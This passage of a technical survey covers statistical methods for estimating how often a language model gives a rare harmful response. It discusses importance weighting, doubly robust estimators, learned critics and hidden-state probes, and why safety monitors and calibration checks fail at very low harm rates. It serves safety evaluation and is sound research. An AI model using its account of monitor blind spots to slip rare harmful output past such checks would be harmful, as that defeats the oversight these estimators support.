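
In the same notation, the self-normalised estimate is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_T(x_i)\,h(x_i)}{\sum_i w_T(x_i)}.$$

The self-normalised estimate usually has lower variance than the sequence-level estimate. With a single response, it returns the old policy's outcome. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes how its average moves from the old policy's value towards the new policy's as the sample grows. When harm is rare, the reduction in variance is negligible, because normalising cancels fluctuations in the total weight, but nearly all the variance comes from the number of harmful responses in the sample. If the weights are unrelated to harm, normalising removes at most a fraction μ of the variance.

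The length of the response matters far more. Suppose $\log\rho_t$ varies independently from token to token, with standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the weight is then roughly normal, and the effective sample size is $e^{-\sigma^2T}$ times the actual sample size. If the weights are unrelated to harm, the number of responses needed rises by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2T}$.

| Spread per token (σ) | Effective share of the sample, 100 tokens | Effective share, 500 tokens | Old responses for a 10% error at $\mu=10^{-5}$, 500 tokens |
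|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 82% | $1.2\times10^{7}$ |
| 0.05 | 78% | 29% | $3.5\times10^{7}$ |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.7% | $1.5\times10^{9}$ |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | $2\times10^{-7}$% | $4.9\times10^{15}$ |

At a spread of 0.1, the probabilities that the two policies give each token typically differ by about 10%, which would be hard to notice in the text. At a spread of 0.2, half of all 500-token responses have a weight below 1/20,000, so a typical estimate is close to zero.

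Real ratios can be worse than this calculation suggests. Li and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps while the sampling program kept using the models' initial weights. With importance weighting, the 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed as close to on-policy training as two on-policy runs were to each other, but only until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. This drop came three steps earlier than a normal approximation had predicted because the real ratios had heavy tails.

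Many training methods use only the current token's ratio, which stays close to 1. This ratio corrects for how often the old policy chose that token but not for how often it reached the preceding prefix, so it cannot give an unbiased estimate of μ.

### Tokens the old policy could never choose

Like any proposal, the old policy must give some probability to every harmful response that the new one can produce. This condition is called *overlap*, and ordinary sampling settings can break it. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines nucleus, or top-p, sampling as keeping the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. Both methods then rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep and give every other token a probability of exactly zero.

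Rare harm often follows unlikely openings, which these settings remove. In the earlier example, almost all of the policy's harm comes from the one response in 10,000 that begins with "Sure". A log sampled with top-p at 0.95 contains no such responses. As the log grows, the estimate for the full policy converges to at most $10^{-6}$, about 3% of the true value. The missing opening lowers the average weight only from 1 to 0.9999, so the weights barely show the problem.

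The opposite case is less serious. If the old policy sampled without truncation and the new one truncates, overlap holds, but any response containing an excluded token gets a weight of zero, which reduces the usable data. If an average of 1% of the old policy's probability falls on excluded tokens at each step, only 13% of 200-token responses keep a positive weight.

Developers have met this problem in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that truncation "violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilizes training". Its remedy is to record which tokens the sampler allowed and apply the same restriction when computing the new policy's probabilities. This restores overlap, but an evaluator who did the same would estimate the harm probability of a restricted policy that cannot produce the rare openings. *Stale but Stable* (2026) turns truncation off during sampling, which keeps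 the unrestricted policy's harm probability as the quantity being estimated. Reweighting alone does not fix the problem. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), importance ratios or clipping under truncation left 98% of the unwanted drift after one update. The same paper surveyed training software and published recipes. Of the 55 that disclosed their sampler, 7 trained with a mismatch and no correction.

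### The doubly robust estimate

A critic can make the estimate depend less on the weights. Let $u$ be the part of a response that the weights cover. The new policy generates $u$ with probability $p(u)$ and the old one with probability $b(u)$. Given $u$, the response is harmful with probability $\psi(u)$. For old responses, $u$ must be the whole response because the old policy wrote all of it, and the critic's prediction $V(u)$ estimates the judge's label. For fresh responses, $u$ can be any prefix.

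The harm probability is the critic's average prediction plus its average shortfall:

$$\mu=\sum_u p(u)V(u)+\sum_u p(u)\,[\psi(u)-V(u)].$$

The evaluator can compute the first sum without any labels, averaging over unlabelled responses from the new policy if there are too many terms. The second sum is an average over the new policy, which importance weighting can estimate from labelled old responses. Together they give the one-step *doubly robust* estimate:

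$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}=\sum_u p(u)V(u)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(u_i)\,[h_i-V(u_i)].$$

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, introduced this form for problems such as choosing advertisements, where the log shows the result only for the advertisement that was displayed. They did not assume that the logging probabilities were known. If the evaluator uses approximate weights $\hat w$, subtracting the two formulas above gives the bias:

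$$\mathbb E[\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}]-\mu=\sum_u b(u)\,[\hat w(u)-w(u)]\,[\psi(u)-V(u)].$$

Each term in the bias is a weight error times a critic error, so the bias vanishes if either the weights or the critic's predictions are exact. If all the weights are 10% too high and all the critic's predictions are a tenth of the correct values, the estimate is 9% too high on average. Using only the weights would give an estimate 10% too high on average, and using only the critic would give one 90% too low.

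This protection is weaker for rare harm, because the bias depends on the critic's absolute error, which can be small and still be many times larger than μ. Suppose μ is $10^{-5}$ and the critic predicts $10^{-3}$ for every response. With weights 10% too high, the doubly robust estimate averages $-8.9\times10^{-5}$, an impossible value for a probability. Plain importance sampling with the same weights would be only 10% too high. A critic accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point can therefore make the estimate much worse than using no critic. The correction also has no data on responses to which the old policy gives zero probability, so the critic's error on those responses remains in full.

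As with guided sampling, the evaluator must train the critic on separate data. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log into parts and correcting each part with a critic trained on the rest, so that every response contributes to the final estimate. With only ten harmful responses in the log, a two-way split leaves about five for training each critic.

Jiang and Li extended the estimate to sequences by applying the one-step formula at every step. For text with one label at the end, start from $D_T=h(x)$ and work backwards:

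$$D_{t-1}=\bar V(s_{t-1})+\rho_t\,[D_t-V(s_t)],\qquad \bar V(s)=\sum_u p(u\mid s)\,V(s,u).$$

The estimate from one response is $D_0$. Thomas and Brunskill write the recursion out as a sum, which for text becomes

$$D_0=\bar V(s_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}w_t\,[\bar V(s_t)-V(s_t)]+w_T\,[h(x)-V(s_T)].$$

Each bracket before the last compares the critic's average prediction one token ahead with its current prediction. An exact critic makes every bracket zero, so a single response would give μ exactly. Thomas and Brunskill note that this requires each action to determine its result. Text satisfies this condition because the chosen token determines the next prefix. A conversation with a user, a call to an outside tool or a judge whose verdicts vary would add randomness that even an exact critic cannot remove. Jiang and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no unbiased estimator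 can remove it.

With an inexact critic, their variance theorem reduces for text to

$$\operatorname{Var}(D_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_b\!\left[w_{t-1}^2\,\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\rho_t\,[V(s_t)-\psi(s_t)]\,\big|\,s_{t-1}\bigr)\right],$$

where $w_0=1$. The squared weight multiplies the critic's errors at each token, so late errors in a long response can dominate the total. Computing $\bar V$ also costs as much as using the critic to guide the choice of every token.

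### When the weights are exact

A language model computes the probability of every token it samples, so an evaluator with both models can calculate the weights directly, whereas an advertiser may have to guess how an old system chose its advertisements. If the token probabilities are right and overlap holds, the weight error is zero and the estimate is unbiased with any critic fixed in advance. The critic then affects only the variance, and lower variance is the only benefit Jiang and Li claim for it in their setting.

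In practice the probabilities are often slightly wrong, because the software that generates text quickly and the software that trains a model perform the same arithmetic in different ways. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two on identical Qwen3-8B weights and found clear differences in token probabilities, including positions where the most likely token changed. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the gap between the two programs' probabilities was small early in training and widened as the policy became more confident. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the two programs may also select different parameters for the same input. *DeepSeek-V3.2* records the selection during sampling and enforces it in training.

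Li and colleagues also list several record-keeping errors. A sampler may draw from a truncated distribution but return the probabilities from before truncation. If the log stores only text, retokenizing it may produce different tokens from those the model sampled. Filtering responses by their outcome before storing them changes the distribution in a way that the token probabilities don't reflect. An evaluator can avoid these errors by storing the sampled tokens of every response, along with the probabilities used to sample them.

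Sometimes the probabilities are unavailable. Landesberg and Narayan found that the major closed providers did not let outsiders compute a chat model's probability for a given text. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) address a related problem, where the training data come from an unknown model or a mixture of models. They estimate the missing policy by fine-tuning a model on the responses. Their estimate of how often people prefer one policy to another is doubly robust for the same reason as above. They also cap very large ratios to stabilise training. When harm is rare, a cap can make the estimate too low. If a harmful response should have a weight of 100 and the cap is 10, the estimate loses 90% of that response's contribution.

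### Why the correction helps little when harm is rare

The effect of rarity is easiest to see with fresh responses from the policy itself, where every weight is 1. Suppose the critic is exact at some prefix $u$, such as the first token, and the evaluator uses it only as a correction. The variance of counting splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu)=\operatorname{Var}[\psi(u)]+\mathbb E[\psi(u)(1-\psi(u))].$$

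The correction removes the variance of ψ between prefixes. It leaves the average of $\psi(1-\psi)$, which comes from not knowing how each response will continue. For small μ, the fraction removed is approximately

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\psi(u)^2]}{\mu}=\mathbb E[\psi(u)\mid \text{the response ends in harm}].$$

The critic therefore cuts the variance tenfold only if it is applied at a point where the responses that end in harm already had, on average, a 90% chance of doing so.

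Early prefixes are far from that. In the two-branch example, the dangerous first token leads to harm only 1% of the time, so using an exact first-token critic as a correction cuts the variance by 0.9%. Using the same critic as a guide with square-root tilting cuts it by a factor of 6.4. For the policy that occasionally begins with "Sure", an exact correction after the first token removes 29% of the variance, while exact guidance reduces it by a factor of 28.

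A correction does so little because it does not make harmful responses any more common. Suppose we sample 1,000 responses in the two-branch example, and ten begin with the dangerous token. The exact critic's average prediction is the correct answer, $1.1\times10^{-4}$. In about nine samples out of ten, none of the responses is harmful. The correction then subtracts the critic's average prediction over the sample, also $1.1\times10^{-4}$, and the estimate is zero. If one response is harmful, the estimate is $10^{-3}$, about nine times too high. Both estimates are almost exactly what counting harmful responses would give, even though the critic's uncorrected prediction was right.

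Correcting at every token could do much better, but requires the critic to be accurate where ψ changes most. In the two-branch example, about 90% of the variance arises after the dangerous token, in the 1% of responses that contain it. Ordinary sampling also provides the least training data for prefixes containing that token. False alarms elsewhere also add variance. If μ is $10^{-5}$ and the critic wrongly predicts a 10% chance of harm for one harmless prefix in a thousand, that error alone adds as much variance as the plain counting estimate has.

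An evaluator with an accurate critic may therefore get a smaller error by not correcting it. In a simulated task where a learned model of the environment quickly became accurate, Thomas and Brunskill found that the plug-in estimate beat their self-normalised doubly robust one. In another task, the learned model settled on the wrong answer, and the doubly robust estimate kept improving while the plug-in estimate did not. They propose a blend of the two, called MAGIC, weighted to minimise the estimated squared error. MAGIC estimates the bias of a plug-in estimate by its distance to a confidence interval around the doubly robust one. With rare harm, this comparison is likely to fail when it would be most useful. If the sample has no harmful responses, resampling it produces none either, so a bootstrap interval lies close to zero and a correct prediction of $10^{-4}$ looks biased.

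### Tests on language models

Landesberg and Narayan tested these estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The old policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The policies to evaluate were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored every response for quality from 0 to 1, in place of expensive human labels. A much cheaper model also scored the responses, and the evaluator could calibrate those scores against a small share of GPT-5's. Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 estimators over 16,250 runs, varying the sample size and the share of GPT-5 scores available.

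The raw weights failed badly. Stabilising them by averaging smoothed versions that rise or fall steadily with the cheap judge's score raised the effective sample size above 80% for every policy.

| Policy evaluated | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised | Old responses typical of this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, new system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
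| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Importance sampling with stabilised weights also ranked policies poorly, putting 47% of pairs in the right order when guessing would get 50%. Scoring fresh responses with the calibrated cheap judge got 94.4%, and the best doubly robust estimate, which also used weighted old responses, got 94.1%.

Landesberg and Narayan conclude that a high effective sample size does not guarantee coverage, meaning that the old policy often produced the kinds of response typical of the new one. The final column of the table is their measure of coverage. They define a typical response by its average probability per token under the new policy, with a threshold that includes 90% of that policy's own responses. For a region with probability α under the new policy and β under the old one, they prove that the standard error is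 at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where σ is the least amount of random variation in the label for any response in the region and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute probability within it.

The conclusion is sound, but coverage in this sense explains only part of the failure. With α at 0.9 and β at 0.19, the first factor is only about twice what it would be with full coverage. Poor overlap raised the reported standard errors by factors of 24 to 61, so most of the increase must come from mismatch within the region. The bound also falls to zero when the judge always gives the same response the same label, as is common in harm testing. A simpler explanation for the poor rankings is that stabilising makes the weights almost equal. At an effective sample size of 95%, they vary by only about 23% around their average, so the estimate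 stays near the old policy's own score whichever policy is being evaluated.

The copy with a new seed is the most informative case because its true weights are all 1, so its effective sample size should have been 100% instead of 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that differences in tokenisation and inconsistent probabilities from the provider's interface caused the gap. By the earlier calculation, random errors of about 5% per token would be enough to produce it over 500 tokens.

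Xiang and colleagues replace the probability ratios in the doubly robust formula with weights that don't require token probabilities. They convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then use a technique called optimal transport to weight the labelled old responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new model's responses. A theorem about the ordinary doubly robust estimate motivates this change. It shows that when overlap is weak, nearly all the ratios in a typical sample are close to zero, so the correction almost disappears and the critic's bias remains.

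The experiment tested the method on human preferences between chatbot responses, with several small language models as the cheap evaluator. The table gives the average error over ten repetitions in a model's estimated win rate on Chatbot Arena, when a weighted combination of those evaluators supplied the predictions.

| Estimator | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.414 | 0.272 |
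| Doubly robust, with estimated ratios | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Correction without reweighting | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Optimal transport weights | 0.049 | 0.010 |

Token probabilities were unavailable, so the competing methods used weights estimated by a classifier. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how they would perform with exact weights. The new method's advantage also depended on the embedding. With a simple word-count representation, the ordinary doubly robust estimate matched or narrowly beat the new method in two of four comparisons.

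Neither study tested a rare outcome. Landesberg and Narayan estimated average quality scores, most of them around 0.75, and Xiang and colleagues estimated win rates. An error of 0.01 is excellent for a win rate but is a thousand times larger than a harm probability of $10^{-5}$. The method of Xiang and colleagues also assumes that the critic's errors change gradually between neighbouring texts, which may not hold where one added detail makes a harmless answer dangerous. The method's weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so if none of the labelled old responses is harmful, the correction can only lower the critic's estimate.

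## Checking critics against repeated sampling: how well they learn the probability of a rare outcome

A critic's usefulness depends on the size of its errors, which depends partly on its training target. In Monte Carlo training, the target at every prefix is the final label of the response, 0 or 1. In *bootstrapping*, which reinforcement learning researchers also call temporal difference learning, the target is the critic's own prediction one or more tokens later, and the label is used only at the end. (The statistical bootstrap, which resamples a data set, is a different technique.) Bootstrapping can have a very large advantage when the outcome is rare, but that advantage mostly disappears for text, and direct checks of critics on language models have had discouraging results.

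### Learning a rare probability from common steps

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, study a system that moves at random among $n$ states until it leaves a given region. They estimate, among other quantities, the chance that it leaves by a rare exit. A Monte Carlo estimate counts the complete runs that end there. Their bootstrapped estimator uses short recordings, which may contain only a single move, so no recording has to run from the start to the rare exit. It estimates the probability of each move and then solves for the exit probabilities consistent with those estimates. Like splitting, it builds up the rare probability from the probabilities of much more common steps, which take far less data to estimate.

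Cheng and Weare prove a bound on this estimator's error under three assumptions. The recordings must start in every state reasonably often, with each state getting at least a share $\alpha/n$ of them. The system must be able to get from any state in the region to any other state through moves that each have at least a fixed probability $c$, however large $n$ is. Finally, long jumps must be very unlikely: if two states are $d$ such moves apart, the chance of jumping directly between them can be at most $Ce^{-\beta d^2}$. For a large number of recordings $M$, the squared relative error is then at most about

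$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{C}{\alpha}\,e^{(\log c)^2/\beta}\,n^3.$$

The probability of the rare exit does not appear in this bound. The amount of data needed grows at most as the cube of the number of states, even in systems where the amount needed for counting grows exponentially. Simulations with 20, 40 and 80 states agreed with the theorem.

The result depends heavily on where the recordings start. When Cheng and Weare drew starting states from the long-run distribution of the system, which rarely visits some states, the bootstrapped error grew exponentially too. With 80 states, the estimator usually failed to produce an estimate. Responses sampled from a language model have the same problem, because they rarely reach dangerous prefixes.

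Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, trace the gain to pooling data from different paths that reach the same state. Their main example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page that all lead to the same checkout page. Suppose each version gets 10,000 visitors, 1% of them click through to the checkout, and 0.1% of those buy. Each version then has a sales rate of $10^{-5}$ and on average 0.1 sales, so estimating the rate by counting its sales gives a relative error of about 320%. Bootstrapping instead multiplies each version's click rate by a single purchase rate, estimated from all 10,000 people who reached the checkout across the 100 versions. This reduces the relative error to about 33%.

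They prove that this sharing accounts for the whole gain. For a later state $s'$, let $C(s,s')$ be the fraction of visits to $s'$ that came through $s$. In large samples, the ratio of the bootstrapted estimate's squared error at $s$ to the Monte Carlo estimate's equals a weighted average of $C(s,s')$. A later state gets more weight if runs from $s$ visit it often and if its next step resolves more uncertainty. In the shop, each version accounts for only 1% of visits to the checkout, and the ratio is about 0.011.

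### Prefixes never merge

A prefix contains every token so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it, whereas shop visitors can reach the checkout page by different routes. The possible responses therefore form a tree, and every response that reaches a continuation $s'$ of $s$ has passed through $s$. This makes $C(s,s')$ equal to 1 for every such $s'$, so bootstrapping gains nothing. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the benefit also vanishes in the shop example if the state records which page the visitor came from.

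For a critic that is simply a lookup table, with a separate entry for each prefix, the two methods give exactly the same answer. Let $N(s)$ be the number of sampled responses that begin with $s$, and $H(s)$ the number of those that end in harm. The entry for a finished response is its label, which equals $H/N$. Suppose the entries one token after $s$ also equal $H/N$. Bootstrapping then sets

$$V(s)=\sum_u\frac{N(s,u)}{N(s)}\cdot\frac{H(s,u)}{N(s,u)}=\frac{H(s)}{N(s)}.$$

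Bootstrapping backwards to the bare prompt gives the harmful share of all samples, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. So if a million responses contain no harm, the bootstrapped table also gives zero. Responses to other prompts don't help, because their prefixes are different.

Cheng and Weare's theorem does not apply to the lookup table, because a response cannot return to an earlier prefix, which violates the theorem's second assumption. Even if it did apply, its bound is proportional to the cube of the number of prefixes, and there are so many prefixes that the bound would be useless.

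Unlike the shop, a language model provides the exact probability of each next token. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses these probabilities in place of observed frequencies. It builds a tree of continuations with limited depth and a restricted set of tokens at each step, has a judge label every endpoint, and works backwards to the prompt in a single pass. The result is exact for the restricted tree but leaves out any harm that begins with an excluded token. With sampled responses, exact probabilities remove only the noise in how often each branch occurs. For the first token of the earlier two-branch example, this noise is 0.9% of the variance, so removing it gives the same small gain as using an exact critic as a correction.

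### Generalisation as approximate merging

Any real gain must therefore come from generalisation. A neural critic in effect merges prefixes with similar internal representations by giving them similar predictions, so training on a harmful response that begins "Sure, here are the steps" also raises its prediction for "Certainly, here are the steps". A critic trained on final labels also generalises this way, but bootstrapping can add to the benefit because a prediction learned at one late prefix becomes the target for many earlier ones.

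Merging also introduces bias. Suppose that in the shop, visitors from 99 of the pages buy at the checkout 0.1% of the time, but visitors from the last page buy 10% of the time. The pooled purchase rate is about 0.2%, which is twice the correct rate for the 99 ordinary pages and one fiftieth of the correct rate for the unusual one. More data will not correct these errors. A critic has the same bias when it gives a dangerous prefix a prediction similar to those for the many harmless prefixes that resemble it. Its average prediction over all prefixes may be right even though its prediction for the dangerous one is far too low. This is the most damaging kind of error when the critic guides sampling.

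Cheikhi and Russo say that how much of the past a critic should forget is an open question. Their theory, like Cheng and Weare's, covers only lookup-table critics, so the accuracy of a neural critic has to be measured.

### Direct checks on reasoning tasks

The most direct test is to stop a response partway, sample many continuations from that prefix, and compare the observed success rate with the critic's prediction. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical problems in *VinePPO*, first released in 2024. They tested the critic used in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic predicted whether DeepSeekMath 7B, an open model, would reach the correct answer. They sampled 256 continuations at each reasoning step, giving a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points.

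The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the sampled rate rose during training, but only to about 65%. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Their alternative to the critic averages the results of fresh continuations, nine per step by default, and it picked the best step much more reliably, so near-ties between the steps can't explain the critic's failure. The critic's errors also grew as the response went on, perhaps because later steps look less like the training data.

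Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, did not reveal these flaws. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can probably score that well by identifying which problems are easy, without identifying which steps matter.

In *TPPO* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues ran a larger check on Qwen3-8B-Base, another open model. At each of five training checkpoints, they took eight responses to each of 64 problems and sampled 128 continuations at nine places along every response. Between neighbouring places, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled success rate 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with the 50% a coin flip would give.

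Noise in the sampled rates explains some of this. Many steps barely change the chance of success, and the sign of a tiny change between two sampled rates is close to random. But in a separate comparison with the policy held fixed, a standard critic did little better on clearer changes. It got the sign right for 50.5% of all non-zero changes and 51.2% of those larger than one standard error. The decline during training is harder to interpret because the policy was also changing. The number of non-zero changes fell from 2,765 to 1,991 out of 4,096, so the first and last scores come from quite different sets of steps.

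Wang and colleagues propose a critic that adds up changes in log-odds. In terms of harm, the relevant identity is

$$\log\frac{\psi(s,u)}{1-\psi(s,u)}-\log\frac{\psi(s)}{1-\psi(s)}=\log\frac{\Pr(u\mid s,\text{harm})}{\Pr(u\mid s,\text{no harm})}.$$

In the earlier example, where the policy rarely opens with "Sure", that word raises ψ from $3.1\times10^{-5}$ to 0.3. The rise is 9.5 on the log-odds scale, because harmful responses are about 14,000 times as likely as harmless ones to begin with "Sure". This scale looks well suited to rare harm, since a tenfold error is about the same size at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-2}$. In the fixed-policy comparison, the new critic got 52.7% of all changes right and 53.9% of the larger ones, which is better than chance but poor.

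Both groups trained their critics on final outcomes, so bootstrapping did not cause these failures. They show that a large network with plenty of examples can still fail to learn how the chance of success changes within a response. The implications for guided sampling are less clear, because the direction test counts every non-zero change equally, while a guide depends mostly on the few tokens that change ψ a lot. A critic could be right about those tokens and wrong about the rest.

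### When one response in 100,000 is harmful

Successes were common in both studies, so the critics saw many examples of each outcome. An outcome with a probability of $10^{-5}$ would appear two or three times in 500 training batches of 512 responses, which is roughly the scale of the TPPO run.

PPO critics usually minimise squared error, which would also barely penalise a critic for ignoring the few harmful examples. If every prefix has a ψ of $10^{-5}$, a critic that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of $10^{-5}$, and an exact critic improves on that by only one part in 100,000. Cross-entropy, which scores the logarithm of the predicted probability, is more sensitive. A prediction ten times too low raises the expected loss by about 11%, and a prediction of exactly zero makes the loss infinite if a harmful response appears. Even so, two or three harmful examples leave a relative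 error of about 60% in the estimated overall rate, and the critic would still have to learn how prefixes differ. In training under a safety constraint, a critic that settles near zero would also understate the harm that the constraint is meant to limit.

These checks stop working when harm is this rare. A sample of 128 continuations from a prefix with a ψ of $10^{-5}$ contains no harm 99.9% of the time. If all 4,608 places that Wang and colleagues tested at each checkpoint had that probability, their 590,000 continuations would include about six harmful ones. Nearly every sampled change would be exactly zero, leaving almost nothing to score. The 0.05 tolerance used by Kazemnejad and colleagues would also fail, because a critic that always predicted zero would pass every time.

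Dangerous prefixes still take few samples to check. After "Sure", where ψ is 0.3, 128 continuations give a standard error of 4 percentage points. But such prefixes are hard to find when the policy hardly ever writes them, which is one reason to learn a predictor from weaker agents that fail more often. For ordinary prefixes, an evaluator can pool the evidence, for instance by sampling 1,000 continuations from each of 10,000 prefixes and comparing the total number of harmful responses with the total the critic predicts. At an average ψ of $10^{-5}$, about a hundred responses should be harmful. However, this requires ten million responses and tests only the critic's average, so errors on individual prefixes could cancel.

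### Predicting harm from early hidden states

Several groups have trained predictors specifically for harm. Most use the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes internally at each token. A small classifier that takes these numbers as input is called a *probe*.

Hidden states carry information about the outcome very early. *SafeSwitch* (2025) reports F1 scores above 85% for probes that predict an unsafe response before the model has written anything, and better results after a few tokens. F1 combines the share of unsafe responses that a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In models that reason before answering, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the hidden state at the first reasoning token strongly encodes whether the model will refuse. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*,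 found that a linear probe on the reasoning outperformed GPT-4.1 and human readers at predicting whether the answer would be safe. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later.

A probe that runs before the first token gives the same prediction for every response to a prompt, so its output is a plug-in estimate of μ. The studies train and test such probes across many prompts, so a high score may mean only that the probe can identify which requests the model tends to answer. That ability is useful for a filter, but the score doesn't show whether the probe can distinguish a prompt with a risk of $10^{-3}$ from one with a risk of $10^{-6}$.

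The base rates in these tests are also very high. Chan and colleagues used data in which up to 75% of the examples were unsafe, and weighted the two classes to correct for the imbalance. This weighting makes a probe's output behave as if half of all responses were unsafe. If μ is $10^{-5}$ and nothing else changes, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a harm probability of about one in a thousand.

Where harm was less common, there were too few harmful responses to measure performance well. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the *Foresight* of Fan and colleagues) uses a probe to predict harm from the hidden states at the first token of the response. The paper had three language models judge each response and kept only the unanimous cases. For Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, HarmEval, this left 9 harmful responses and 458 harmless ones, after removing 83 on which the judges disagreed.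 The probe's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 83.06, 26.5 points above the best alternative, and its accuracy was 98.94%. A test set of 94 responses would give these two scores if it contained one harmful response, and the probe caught it but also wrongly flagged one harmless response.

False alarms matter much more when harm is rare. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a text-based critic, StreamGuard, to predict the harmfulness of likely continuations. It caught about 95% of 813 unsafe responses, and in a separate test it wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless responses that superficially resembled unsafe ones. If both rates held at a harm probability of $10^{-5}$, it would raise about 4,700 false alarms for every correct one. *AERIC* (2026) evaluates its hidden-state monitor with a false-alarm budget of 10% of safe cases, which at the same harm probability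 would mean at least 10,000 false alarms for every correct one.

StreamGuard also predicts something slightly different from ψ. Its training targets come from 16 continuations of each prefix, written by four other models and scored by an automated judge. Kavumba and colleagues chose this mixture so that the critic would work with many models. But one model may comply after a prefix that another almost always refuses to continue, so the prediction may not match the harm probability of any particular policy.

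### Calibration at low rates

A critic is *calibrated* if, among prefixes where it predicts a 10% chance of harm, about 10% of responses end in harm. A plug-in estimate needs a calibrated critic, and a critic can rank prefixes well without being calibrated. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines its critic as the probability that a completion will be safe, which is $1-\psi$, and trains it as a binary classifier. In principle this gives calibrated probabilities, but only if the training data match the policy and contain enough harmful responses.

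*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration directly. Its critic uses the policy's next-token probabilities over the first few tokens to predict the chance of an unsafe response. The paper compared these predictions with the unsafe share among 16 continuations of the same prefix, using two measures. The Brier score is here the average squared difference between the prediction and that share. Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into ten equal ranges, finds the gap between the mean prediction and the mean observed share in each, and averages the gaps. For Qwen3-8B on one data set, the critic had a Brier score of 0.0141 and an expected calibration error of 0.0249, compared with 0.1151 and 0.0979 for the best competing system.

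This is good evidence of calibration when unsafe continuations are common, as they are for many of the harmful prompts in safety data sets, but it provides very little evidence about rare harm. With 16 continuations, the observed share moves in steps of 6.25 percentage points, and at a ψ of $10^{-5}$ only about one prefix in 6,000 would have a share above zero. The lowest of the ten ranges runs from 0 to 0.1, so predictions of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ fall into the same range.

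The table below shows how three critics would score if every prefix had a ψ of $10^{-5}$ and the evaluator somehow knew it exactly.

| Critic's prediction at every prefix | Plug-in estimate | Predictions within 0.05 of ψ | Average squared error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | 100% | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | Exact | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 100 times too high | 100% | $9.8\times10^{-7}$ | $9.9\times10^{-4}$ |

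The critic whose predictions are a hundred times too high has a calibration error 25 times smaller than the one Huang and colleagues report. A useful test at low rates would have to measure relative error, for example by grouping predictions by order of magnitude and sampling enough continuations in each group to find some harmful ones.

Statistical guarantees also require harmful examples. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) combines probes with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to bound how often a prediction is wrong. At a harm probability of $10^{-5}$, a 1% bound on all errors is useless, because a probe that never raises an alarm is wrong only 0.001% of the time. Guaranteeing that the probe misses at most 10% of harmful responses requires at least nine harmful held-out examples, which would take about 900,000 ordinary samples to collect.

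A badly calibrated probe could still be a useful guide if it ranks responses well. Suppose μ is $10^{-5}$ and a probe on the opening tokens flags 90% of the responses that will end in harm and 1% of the others. Then ψ is about $9\times10^{-4}$ after a flagged opening and $10^{-6}$ after any other. Square-root tilting with these two values would cut the variance about sixfold compared with counting, whatever the probe's own estimates were.

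That gain depends on the probe still ranking well on prompts where harm is rare, and the evidence on transfer is not encouraging. In *ForeSight*, probes for Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on one of five benchmarks. Their F1 scores were between 64 and 79 on that benchmark and averaged between 42 and 59 on the other four.

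## Tests of estimators guided by a critic

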